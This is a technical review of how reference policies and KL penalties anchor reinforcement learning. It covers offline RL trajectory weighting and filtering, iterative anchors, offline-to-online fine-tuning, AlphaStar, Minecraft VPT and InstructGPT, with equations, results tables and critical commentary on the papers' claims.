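Another way to improve the anchor is to change the data that define it. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) shows that sampling some trajectories more often than others is equivalent to training on data from a different behavior policy. If that implicit policy is better than the original, any algorithm that stays close to its data gets a better anchor without being modified.

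They choose the weights w_i, which sum to one, by maximizing

Σ w_i G_i − α Σ w_i log w_i

where G_i is the return of trajectory i, meaning its total reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. The second term rewards spreading the weight. The solution is w_i ∝ exp(G_i/α), which is the tilted reference once more, with the evenly weighted dataset as the reference and α in place of β.

If five of 100 trajectories have a return of 1 and the rest 0, then at α = 1 the five good ones get 12.5% of the weight instead of 5%. At α = 0.1 they get 99.9%, and the algorithm is in effect learning from five trajectories. Hong and colleagues' error bound is a reason to avoid this, since it guarantees that the weighted average return is close to the implicit policy's true performance only if the weight isn't concentrated on a few trajectories.

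To predict where weighting will help, they use the positive-sided variance of the returns, which is the average squared distance above the mean, counting returns below the mean as zero. If a share p of the data comes from an expert who always gets 1 and the rest from a novice who always gets 0, this variance equals p(1 − p)². It is zero when all the data comes from only one of them and highest at p = 1/3.

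Hong and colleagues tested the weights on 62 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for simulated control tasks, using plain behavior cloning (BC) and three offline RL algorithms. TD3+BC adds a BC term to a standard actor-critic method, CQL lowers the Q-values of actions outside the data, and IQL trains its critic only on recorded actions. Weighting significantly improved all of them on mixed datasets with a few high-return trajectories, and on more uniform data they performed about as well as they did without it. No sampling scheme helped on datasets with extremely low positive-sided variance.

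#### When a high return is luck

All of this assumes that a high return shows good behavior. In a deterministic environment it does, because repeating the same actions from the same start gives the same return. Otherwise a trajectory may have had an easy starting state or a lucky outcome, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample to show that their guarantee then fails. For starting states they offer a correction, called advantage weighting, which replaces G_i with

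A_i = G_i − V(s_i,0)

where V(s_i,0) is the average return from that trajectory's starting state, estimated by regression on the dataset. A trajectory then gets credit only for doing better than others that began in the same place.

Weighting by return can still favor trajectories that were lucky after the starting state. Suppose that 100 trajectories take a safe action that always returns 0.6, and another 100 from the same state take a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. At α = 0.1, a winning gamble has a weight of about 22,000, against 403 for a safe trajectory and 1 for a losing gamble, so 94% of the weight goes to gambling. The weighted data have an average return of 0.98, but a policy that copied them would earn an average of 0.32, less than the unweighted data's average of 0.45. Advantage weighting does not change this result, because every trajectory has the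 same starting state.

It also matters which networks are trained on the weighted data. Hong and colleagues apply their weights to everything the algorithm trains on, so in this example the critic would also learn that gambling nearly always succeeds. Siegel and colleagues weight only the prior and train the critic on all the data. Their prior would keep the lucky wins too, but the critic could still value the gamble at 0.3 and the safe action at 0.6, so the RL step could move the policy away from the gamble. Hong and colleagues still saw gains in some random environments, where their guarantee doesn't apply.

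#### Keeping only the better episodes

Filtering is a form of weighting in which every weight is zero or one. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed recordings from random, half-trained and expert policies. Before training, they scored each episode by its average reward per step and deleted every episode at or below the average score. They also tried a discounted version of the score.

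They do not discuss luck, which plays little part in their simulators. In the gambling example, a filter at the mean would do better than the steep weights, because it gives a lucky 1 the same weight as a reliable 0.6. It would keep all the safe trajectories and the 30 wins, and a policy that copied those would earn 0.53.

The table gives average returns for TD3+BC, IQL and BEAR, which keeps the policy within the range of actions in the data.

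| Algorithm and data | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR, all episodes | 3,855 | 657 | 177 | 1,755 |
| BEAR, filtered by average reward | 3,506 | 5,576 | 234 | 3,106 |
| BEAR, filtered by discounted reward | 2,898 | 7,845 | 109 | 3,355 |
| IQL, all episodes | 4,591 | 7,473 | 2,217 | 4,164 |
| IQL, filtered by average reward | 4,695 | 10,155 | 2,101 | 4,278 |
| IQL, filtered by discounted reward | 4,480 | 10,540 | 2,297 | 4,705 |
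| TD3+BC, all episodes | 1,767 | 8,769 | 2,649 | 401 |
| TD3+BC, filtered by average reward | 1,616 | 10,566 | 2,937 | 1,355 |
| TD3+BC, filtered by discounted reward | 1,244 | 10,874 | 2,767 | 3,934 |

Filtering improved performance in every case on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, sometimes by a lot, but reduced it in five of the six cases on Ant. Chen and colleagues write that each method improved on three of the four tasks under either score, but their table shows that BEAR with the discounted score improved on only two. The table has no error margins, so the small differences are weak evidence.

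The discounted score looks doubtful. With the formula as printed and γ = 0.99, a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step scores about 30 if its episode ends after 200 steps and about 10 if it lasts 1,000, so the filter can rank a run that ends in a fall above a longer one. That would fit the results on Ant, where the discounted filter did worse than the plain one with all three algorithms, but not those on Walker2d, where it did better with all three.

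Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the bad episodes in training while constraining the policy only on the good ones. They report that this did not work well, but give no figures. One would expect this result if the anchor mainly serves to keep the policy where the critic is reliable, since the critic can be just as wrong in the states of a bad episode.

### An anchor that improves during training

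Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested how much the anchor's quality matters in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They separately cloned the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories in each of four D4RL datasets, then ran the same algorithm on the full dataset with each clone as its anchor. The best clone gave better results than the worst on all four datasets, and every trained policy performed about as well as its anchor or better.

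Their own method looks for a good anchor automatically. It starts from the behavior policy, π_0 = π_D, and repeats two steps:

- train a critic for the current policy π_t
- set π_{t+1} to the policy that maximizes E[Q(s, a)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_t), where τ is the penalty's strength

Each new policy then serves as the next anchor. (Reference resets for language models follow a similar pattern.) Every round tilts the last policy by exp(Q/τ), so after t rounds

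π_t(a | s) ∝ π_D(a | s) exp( [Q_0(s, a) + … + Q_{t−1}(s, a)] / τ )

Under this formula, tilting cannot raise an action's probability from zero, so the exact algorithm never relies on a value for an action missing from the data, however many rounds it runs. No round can make the policy worse, for the same reason that the optimum in the first section could not be worse than its anchor. But the pull toward the behavior policy's proportions fades as the sum in the exponent grows. For example, Anchor A from the first section gives its best response a probability of one in a thousand. With τ = 1, that response stays rare in every round if the anchor is fixed, but overtakes the middle response in the 18th round if the anchor moves.

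For problems with finitely many states and actions, Hu and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best policy using only actions found in the data. After t rounds its shortfall in any state is at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) √(2 log|A| / t)

where |A| is the number of actions. This bound seems too generous. It depends on the number of actions but not on how rare the best one is in the data, and the result behind it assumes a uniform starting policy. From that start, the KL from the best policy to the starting policy is at most log|A|. From a behavior policy that takes the best action one time in a thousand, it is 6.9, and one would expect a correspondingly slower approach.

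In a small grid world, the data came from a policy that moved away from the goal 80% of the time. Training with a moving anchor still found the shortest path at every penalty strength tested, while training with a fixed anchor failed to find it when the penalty was strong.

#### What happens with neural networks

With neural networks, the moving anchor performed poorly when used alone. Hu and colleagues think the reason is that a few gradient steps only approximate each round's optimum. The policy strays slightly outside the data, that policy becomes the next anchor, and the errors accumulate. Their practical version therefore keeps a second penalty toward the original behavior policy. With π̄ for the moving reference, it maximizes in essence

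E[Q(s, a)] − τλ KL(π ‖ π̄) − τ(1 − λ) KL(π ‖ π_D)

where λ divides the penalty between the two anchors. At λ = 0.1 the policy learned quickly but ended up too close to the data. At 0.9 it could drift, and final results were sometimes poor. They used 0.5 or 0.7.

This second penalty changes what the method converges to. If training settles, the policy and its reference become the same, and the optimum satisfies π ∝ π_D exp(Q / (τ(1 − λ))). A *fixed* behavior anchor has the same optimum if its penalty is weakened from τ to τ(1 − λ), which is 30% to 50% of τ in the paper's settings. (The paper prints an extra factor of λ on the last term, which would make the penalty weaker still.) In the basic version, the reference is only two gradient steps old, so the policy stays close to it. The moving anchor then mostly slows the updates, and part of the gain may come from a weaker pull toward the data.

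The results in the table partly test this idea. They are D4RL scores averaged over three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything an agent collected while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from both medium and expert policies. The matched version of TD3+BC uses the same τ as the moving anchor, and the version with a changing penalty adjusts the penalty's strength during training. In the last column, two policies learn at the same time, and the one with the higher estimated value serves as the reference.

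| Data | TD3+BC | TD3+BC, matched penalty | TD3+BC, changing penalty | Moving anchor | Moving anchor, two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 18.8 | – | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| Medium | 63.8 | 69.2 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Medium-replay | 62.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Medium-expert | 99.6 | 92.6 | 102.8 | 104.0 | 105.6 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 104.9 | 107.6 | 106.4 | 107.0 |

Compared with ordinary TD3+BC, the moving anchor gains about 20 points on medium and medium-replay data and almost nothing on expert data, where the behavior policy was already a good anchor. But a fixed anchor with a changing penalty scores within four points of the moving anchor in every row where both have results, and does slightly better on expert data. Hu and colleagues also chose τ separately for each dataset, generally larger for better data, while ordinary TD3+BC used one setting throughout. Their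 matched comparison removes that advantage, but it gives both versions the same τ, which leaves the moving version with a weaker pull toward the data.

The evidence for the moving anchor is stronger on six maze datasets, where a four-legged robot has to join parts of different trajectories to reach the goal. The moving anchor averaged 69, compared with 27 for ordinary TD3+BC and 31 for the matched version. The fixed anchor was not tested at the reduced strength, however, so the maze results are also inconclusive. Some methods work well on certain tasks without an anchor. EDAC, which uses disagreement among many critics to avoid unfamiliar actions, averaged 83 across the robots in the table, compared with 80 for the moving anchor, but scored only 3 on the mazes.

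### From recorded data to live practice

A policy trained offline often continues training in the real environment, and its performance can collapse when it makes that switch. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, studied the case where the original dataset is no longer available and only the pretrained policy and critic remain. In their tests with CQL, removing the old data often caused a sharp early drop in performance. Keeping CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions at full strength limited final performance. They also tried holding the critic near its pretrained version, which slowed the critic's drift but didn't prevent the collapse.

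Their method anchors the policy instead. Training maximizes

E[Q_t(s, a)] − β_t KL(π ‖ π_off)

where π_off is the frozen pretrained policy. The weight β_t falls in a straight line from its starting value to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps of practice, depending on the task. Some tasks also keep a small part of CQL's penalty.

#### The price of a weak pretrained policy

To explain when the anchor should stay, Cho and colleagues split the regret into parts. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over the whole of training. Suppose the anchor holds for T₁ steps, with the KL from the policy to π_off within δ_t at step t, and an ordinary learner takes over for the remaining T₂ steps. Then

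Regret ≤ T₁ Δ_off + C Σ √δ_t + Regret_base(T₂)

Here Δ_off is the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the pretrained one, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The middle term accounts for the reward the policy can lose by departing from π_off. A KL divergence of δ limits the change in action probabilities to √(δ/2), and Cho and colleagues assume that small changes in the policy cause only proportionally small changes in the states it visits.

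The first term measures how far the pretrained policy falls short of the best possible success rate. If the best possible rate is 100%, the shortfall per anchored step is 0.3 for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and 0.9 for one that succeeds 10% of the time. An unanchored learner that collapses to zero success falls short by 1 per step, so leaving aside the middle term, the anchor reduces the shortfall by 0.7 per step in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. The anchor is worth keeping for as long as an unanchored learner would do worse than the pretrained policy. Cho and colleagues call the bound an interpretation and do not claim that it guarantees convergence. Their actual penalty also doesn't enforce the limits δ_t, which refer to the states that π_off would visit.

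#### Results

The table compares ANCHOR with WSRL, which had the highest average final success rate among the alternatives. WSRL first collects some experience with the frozen pretrained policy and then trains without an anchor. All figures are success rates in percent. The drop is the starting rate minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

| Task | ANCHOR: start | Drop | Final | WSRL: start | Drop | Final |
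|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, diverse data | 33 | 10 | 97 | 24 | 7 | 68 |
| Large maze, play data | 29 | 11 | 96 | 29 | 20 | 95 |
| Kitchen, partial data | 70 | 6 | 100 | 73 | 68 | 93 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 47 | 3 | 81 | 47 | 42 | 72 |
| Robot hand, door | 26 | 26 | 100 | 31 | 31 | 80 |
| Robot hand, pen | 69 | 14 | 100 | 66 | 52 | 97 |

In the kitchen tasks, where a robot arm operates appliances, WSRL lost nearly all of its initial ability while ANCHOR kept almost all of it. On the door task, every method that Cho and colleagues tested, including these two, fell to zero. They tuned ANCHOR separately for each task but mostly ran the alternatives with published settings, so tuning may explain part of the difference in final scores. ANCHOR's much smaller drops in the kitchen tasks are harder to explain by tuning, especially since moderate changes to the anchor's strength and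 duration still reduced the collapse.

Their ablations support releasing the anchor. With no anchor, performance collapsed on all three tasks. With a fixed penalty, the collapse was mild, but the final result was lower on the two tasks where the pretrained policy had been mediocre. They also varied the pretrained policy's quality on the pen task and one of the kitchen tasks. Consistent with the bound, the anchor reduced the early drop much more clearly when the starting policy was good. Even with a weak starting policy, the anchor did little harm to the final result, presumably because it was temporary.

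Another comparison used a moving reference that slowly followed the policy, adapted from an earlier method called PROTO. In the large maze with play data, it did about as well as the frozen reference, with a drop of 7 points and a final success rate of 97%. On the pen task, it dropped 46 points, compared with 14 for ANCHOR. The adapted method also changed the critic's targets, so the moving reference may not be the only cause of the difference.

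The other comparison restored the policy's access to the old dataset and used a fading BC term on it as the anchor. With a weight of 10, the BC term nearly matched ANCHOR on the kitchen and pen tasks, but the drop in the maze was 31 points, compared with 11 for ANCHOR. With a weight of 1, it barely reduced the collapse in the kitchen. The BC runs also used a different schedule for the critic's penalty.

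The anchor could not supply abilities that the pretrained policy lacked. On two tasks where that policy almost never succeeded, Cho and colleagues set the anchor's weight to zero from the start. The first, another kitchen task, could still be learned, but on the second, where a robot hand must move an object, every method's success rate stayed near zero. In a larger maze, ANCHOR finished below its own starting performance. Using the anchor and CQL's full penalty throughout training kept success higher for much of the run but did not significantly improve the final result. Cho and colleagues conclude that such a task needs better exploration.

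## Game agents anchored to human play in StarCraft II and Minecraft

RL from scratch makes almost no progress in StarCraft II and Minecraft, so two research teams each first trained a policy to imitate very large numbers of human players. They then kept the policy close to its imitation-trained version during RL, even though they wanted it to play better than most of the people in the data.

### AlphaStar's supervised policy

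StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each move combines a type of action, the units that carry it out and a target, which gives about 10^26 possible choices, and a game lasts thousands of moves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play first from human games and then through RL, with the result of the game as the main reward.

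Vinyals and colleagues began by training one policy for each of the game's three races to imitate human play. They used 971,000 recorded games by people rated above 3,500 on the official ladder, the top 22% of players. An earlier DeepMind project, *StarCraft II* (2017), had used all ranked games. Each policy also received an input, z, that summarizes a player's strategy by listing their first 20 buildings and units, along with everything they had during the game. Vinyals and colleagues set z to zero in 10% of the training so that the policies also learned to play without a given strategy.

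They then tuned each policy on a much smaller set of 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200. When both players used Protoss, one of the game's three races, tuning raised the win rate against the built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. Ladder matches pair players of similar skill, so a single win is weak evidence of good play. The rating threshold therefore probably contributed more to the improvement than the requirement to win.

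The tuned policies averaged a rating of 3,699 against people, above 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the lowest-rated players whose wins they were tuned on. Their small errors probably added up over such long games. But Vinyals and colleagues wanted variety from this stage more than strength, and the tuned policies could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next.

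### Keeping human strategies available during RL

Variety matters because a policy can get stuck on a strategy it already plays well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft but uses them clumsily, it wins less often, so RL steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them properly. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

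Each agent therefore starts as a copy of the supervised policy and receives a KL penalty throughout RL for departing from it. The main agents also play some games with a z taken from a human game, and earn extra reward for building similar things in a similar order. The KL penalty compares probabilities one action at a time, whereas the extra reward encourages the agent to follow a human plan through a whole game, even if it can't yet play that plan well.

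AlphaStar's agents train against a "league" of current and past agents. Some of them, called exploiters, look for weaknesses in the others. The main exploiters reset to the supervised policy every time a copy of them joins the league, and the other exploiters do so a quarter of the time, so human play is also a starting point for new opponents. In a simplified test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of the resets.

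After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races, above 99.8% of ranked human players. It reached these ratings despite being trained with a KL penalty toward a much weaker policy.

### What the human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed by running a smaller version of the training with one map, one race and no exploiters. The ratings in the table use a separate scale, on which a bot that never acts scores 0, the "very easy" built-in bot 418 and the elite bot 603.

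| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Supervised policy, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the supervised policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the very easy bot. Starting from the supervised policy solved that problem, but RL then improved on that policy by only 84 rating points without the KL penalty, compared with 464 with it. The 380-point difference corresponds to winning about 72% of games against the unanchored agent under the paper's rating formula, or about 83% under an approximation printed next to the formula.

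Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so luck in the test games matters little. But the paper gives only one result for each variant and doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs, so the differences of 84 and 140 points are less certain than the 380-point difference.

The comparison shows that AlphaStar benefited from a human anchor, but not which human anchor was best, because no variant anchored RL to the policy from before tuning on the 16,000 expert wins. The only measured benefit of the stricter filter is therefore the supervised policy's gain from 87% to 96% against the elite bot. As the offline RL results showed, an anchor that scores better does not guarantee a better policy after RL.

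The anchor also kept AlphaStar's style of play closer to a person's. Its interface lets it select units anywhere on the map and aim at places outside the camera view more accurately than people can. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the agent does not seem to exploit these abilities, because of what it learned from humans. That suited a match meant to be fair, but it also suggests that a human anchor can keep an agent from exploring useful tactics that people don't use. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports similar evidence from a much smaller experiment, in which the agent trained without a KL penalty developed the strangest strategy of the three tested, presumably because nothing kept it close to human play.

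Another way to favor strong players is to keep weaker players' games in the data but tell the network how strong each player is. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained a network on about 1.4 million games by players rated above 3,500, with each player's rating as an input. They set this input to its highest value when the agent plays, so the network can learn from everyone but imitate the best. Trained only on recorded games, their agent won 90% of its games against the earlier AlphaStar clone. They had also improved the network and added offline RL, so the rating input may account for only part of this result.

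### Learning Minecraft from online videos

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to clone human players from online videos, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. The OpenAI team paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video.

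Cloning these videos produced a general imitation model, which Baker and colleagues call the foundation model. It learned to chop trees, swim, hunt and craft a few items, but it played poorly. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

They then tuned the foundation model on about 3,000 hours of early-game play. To find it, they searched the text accompanying the videos for phrases such as "episode 1" and "from scratch" and kept the first five minutes of each matching video. This filter selects for a stage of the game, while AlphaStar's selects for skilled players and wins. Both teams fixed their choice of data before RL began, whereas advantage-weighted cloning updates it as the policy improves. The tuned "early-game model" made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model, but showed no new kinds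 of behavior.

### Four attempts at a diamond pickaxe

For RL, Baker and colleagues chose the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. The player has to collect wood, make wooden and then stone tools, mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and finally mine diamonds. The agent earns a reward for each item, with larger rewards for later stages.

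The agent uses a mouse and keyboard and acts 20 times a second. To get one log, it has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row, which an agent pressing it at random would manage about once in 10^18 attempts. The table shows how far each run progressed over roughly 1.4 million episodes. Runs with an anchor use a frozen copy of the starting model.

| Starting point | Anchor | Final reward | Progress |
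|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | None | Near 0 | Occasional sticks, no reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, no smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Early-game model | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | None | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The limit in the last row is 4 because the reward rules give at most one point for each of those four kinds of item.

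With its anchor, the early-game run produced an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and diamonds in almost 20%. People asked to make a diamond pickaxe got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and diamonds in 15%, but they made the diamond pickaxe itself more often, in 12% of episodes compared with the agent's 2.5%. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later system, Dreamer 4, collected diamonds without practicing in the game, by training inside a learned simulation of Minecraft, and that it did better than agents based on cloning alone.

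### What happened without the KL penalty

Without the penalty, the early-game run stalled after about 100,000 episodes. It learned to collect only the four items that the early-game model could already get before RL. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills while practicing the first ones. The foundation model had never completed the sequence that leads to smelted iron, but its training videos showed people using furnaces, so it may have had some ability to use one if it got that far. Until it does, the reward does nothing to preserve that ability during RL.

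Suppose an agent carrying ore and a furnace smelts iron once in 10,000 episodes. Over 1.4 million episodes, RL would have about 140 successes to reinforce. If practice on wood and stone reduced the rate to one in 10 million, there would probably be none.

The order of the two policies in the penalty may matter. Baker and colleagues write it as ρ KL(π_pt, π_θ), with the frozen policy first and the trained policy second. If they mean this literally, it is the same order as in a BC term, and it heavily penalizes the trained policy for dropping the anchor's actions. If the frozen policy chooses an action 1% of the time and the trained policy chooses it only once in a million, with the other actions kept in proportion, the KL in this order is about 0.08 and keeps growing as the action becomes rarer. In the usual order, with the trained policy first, the KL is about 0.01 and would hardly rise even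 if the action disappeared.

Baker and colleagues used this penalty in place of the common bonus for random actions, so that when the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, it does roughly what a person might do. They found a strong penalty kept the agent from pursuing the reward, while a weak one didn't protect its skills. They therefore started with ρ = 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds, ρ would be down to 0.027, which leaves the policy much freer to depart from human play.

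The stall may have causes other than forgetting. Without the penalty, the usual learning rate was too high for the agent to learn even to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues reduced it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best of five values they tried. They suspect that the penalty prevents harmful early updates while the value estimates are still poor. The two early-game runs therefore differ in learning rate as well as penalty, and part of the penalty's benefit may come from steadier and faster training. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a training collapse caused by forgetting, but Baker and colleagues describe a stall and call forgetting only the likely cause.

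More recent experiments in other simulated tasks support keeping the anchor frozen. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) studied agents that move from offline to live training without keeping the original data. If the agent keeps cloning its own new experience, its model of past behavior soon loses what it learned from the original data, and the agent's actions become less varied. Freezing that model substantially improved results with three algorithms across seven groups of tasks.

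### Starting point and anchor change together

The early-game run reached a final reward of about 25, compared with about 13 for the foundation run, and only its agent got past the smelting step. But Baker and colleagues changed both the starting point and the anchor, so the gain can't be credited to the filtered anchor alone. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, one that starts from the early-game model with the foundation model as its anchor and one with those roles swapped. They report neither, and their main results come from one training run per setting.

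The run without a penalty had a better starting point than the foundation run, which had an anchor, but it made less progress. A good starting point was therefore not enough in this setup. The early-game model may still have helped mostly as a starting point, and the foundation model might have been just as good an anchor. AlphaStar's ablation separates the effects of the starting point and the penalty more cleanly because it adds the penalty to an unchanged starting policy, but it too uses only one supervised policy as both starting point and anchor.

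It is also unclear why early-game tuning helped with smelting. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back on the project, reports the researchers' hypothesis that the early-game model was more likely to gather resources and make tools. Players rarely smelt iron in their first five minutes, so the tuning data probably contained few direct examples. Perhaps the tuned model reached the furnace stage sooner and more often, which gave it more chances to use what it had learned from the full set of videos.

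### A stronger player as a worse starting point

Baker and colleagues also tuned a third model on 420 hours of people building a simple house with basic materials and wooden or stone tools. Before RL, it was the best of the three at crafting. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, while the early-game model made 2.5 times as many. It could also make stone tools, which the early-game model could not.

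In a preliminary comparison, each model again served as its own anchor, with a starting ρ of 0.4 and no larger rewards for later items. The house-building model learned faster at first. After 800,000 episodes, the early-game model moved slightly ahead and showed signs of smelting iron, so Baker and colleagues chose it for the main experiments. Building a house requires no iron, so the narrower data may have made the house-building model better at early crafting but less likely to try the later steps. The difference in final reward was small, and this comparison also changed the starting point and anchor together. Even so, the house-building model's much higher crafting rate before RL did not predict which run would get further. Developers face the same problem when they choose between a base model and an SFT model as the reference for a language model.

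## InstructGPT: the supervised model or the base model as reference

The SFT model became the standard reference through three OpenAI projects, published in 2019, 2020 and 2022. The last produced InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT. The language models from these projects are long out of date, but developers kept using the SFT model as the reference. The InstructGPT paper also reports a test that used the base model instead.

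### From the starting model to the supervised model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 with RL on human comparisons and penalized KL divergence from the model RL started from. For summarization, that model was GPT-2 itself. For two writing tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful style and in a descriptive style, it was GPT-2 after supervised training on a collection of books. Labelers judged only style in the writing tasks, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the reference to keep the text coherent and on topic.

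Ziegler and colleagues also tried starting RL from a supervised summarizer, which presumably became the reference as well. Labelers preferred the version without supervised training on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. This is weak evidence for the base model, because that version mostly copied whole sentences from the source. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the version with supervised training. Copying keeps a summary accurate, but it is also quick to check, and they suspected that labelers were using it as a shortcut. The labelers even preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time.

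In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a supervised summarizer as the standard starting point and reference for RL. They had trained it on Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The penalty for diverging from it was meant to keep the policy's output varied and close to the reward model's training data. They knew that the supervised model had also learned from poor summaries in its data. RL still improved the policy beyond its demonstrators, with labelers giving the top overall score to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the Reddit posters' and 20% of the supervised model's.

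### The demonstrations and the reference in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same recipe to general requests. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test that included writing responses to sensitive prompts. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, most of which they had written themselves. For the prompts they wrote, half the demonstrations were no longer than 18 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When the contractors compared responses, they agreed with one another 73% of the time.

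Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 at three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. RL maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π(x) ]

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The last term is a BC term whose dataset is the text that GPT-3 was pretrained on, so InstructGPT had two anchors, a model and a dataset.

The symbol π_SFT is a little misleading because the reference was trained differently from the paper's SFT baseline. The baseline trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while the reference trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also tried one epoch, and mixes with 0% and 50% pretraining text. The 10% mix did best in human ratings, though they thought the exact choice mattered little. Each variant was the starting point for RL and presumably its reference too, so this test doesn't isolate the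 effect of the reference.

### Raising the penalty or adding pretraining text

Without the pretraining term, RL made the model worse on several standard tests. The table gives results for the largest models. SQuAD and DROP consist of questions about a passage, scored by overlap with the correct answer. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its figures are the percentage of answers both true and informative. "With examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases.

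| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | RL without pretraining text | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues compared two ways to repair the damage, using their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters). They tracked scores on SQuAD and DROP, along with the validation reward, which is the reward model's average score on held-out prompts.

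Raising γ to 20 or more brought scores on both tests back to GPT-3's level. The validation reward fell somewhat, and human ratings barely changed with γ. The added text also doubled the training time.

The other repair was a stronger KL penalty, with γ set to zero. Ouyang and colleagues raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. Neither SQuAD nor DROP performance fully recovered, and the validation reward fell sharply.

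The InstructGPT paper gives thin evidence on replacing the SFT reference with GPT-3. The main text states that the swap "gives similar results" in the KL experiment, but the appendix explains that the plotted experiment already used GPT-3 as the reference. The paper therefore shows curves only for GPT-3 and compares them with the SFT reference in a single sentence. If that sentence is right, neither reference repaired the damage at any strength tested. The comparison covers two reading tests and the reward model's score but not human ratings, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good anchors.

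The KL penalty still helped when pretraining text was mixed into training. Human ratings were best with a KL coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

### Why text preserved what the reference did not

The SFT reference probably still had the reading skills when RL began. In a longer run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining text, the policy started above GPT-3 on both tests and slipped slightly below it during RL. A loss of skills in the SFT model also can't explain why staying close to the reference failed to preserve them when the reference was GPT-3.

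A better explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in RL. The optimum π* from the first section is defined separately for each prompt and puts no condition on prompts that never come up. The network's behavior on those is a side effect of changes made for other prompts. Questions about a supplied passage made up only 2.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized. Suppose RL changes the answers to these questions enough to give a KL of 5 on each such prompt. At β = 0.02, they add 0.02 × 0.026 × 5 = 0.0026 to the average penalty. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 1 means that labelers should prefer the better response 73% of the time, so 0.0026 is negligible. At β = 2 they would add 0.26, but every unit of KL on every other prompt would then lower the objective for that prompt by 2, and the policy could hardly improve.

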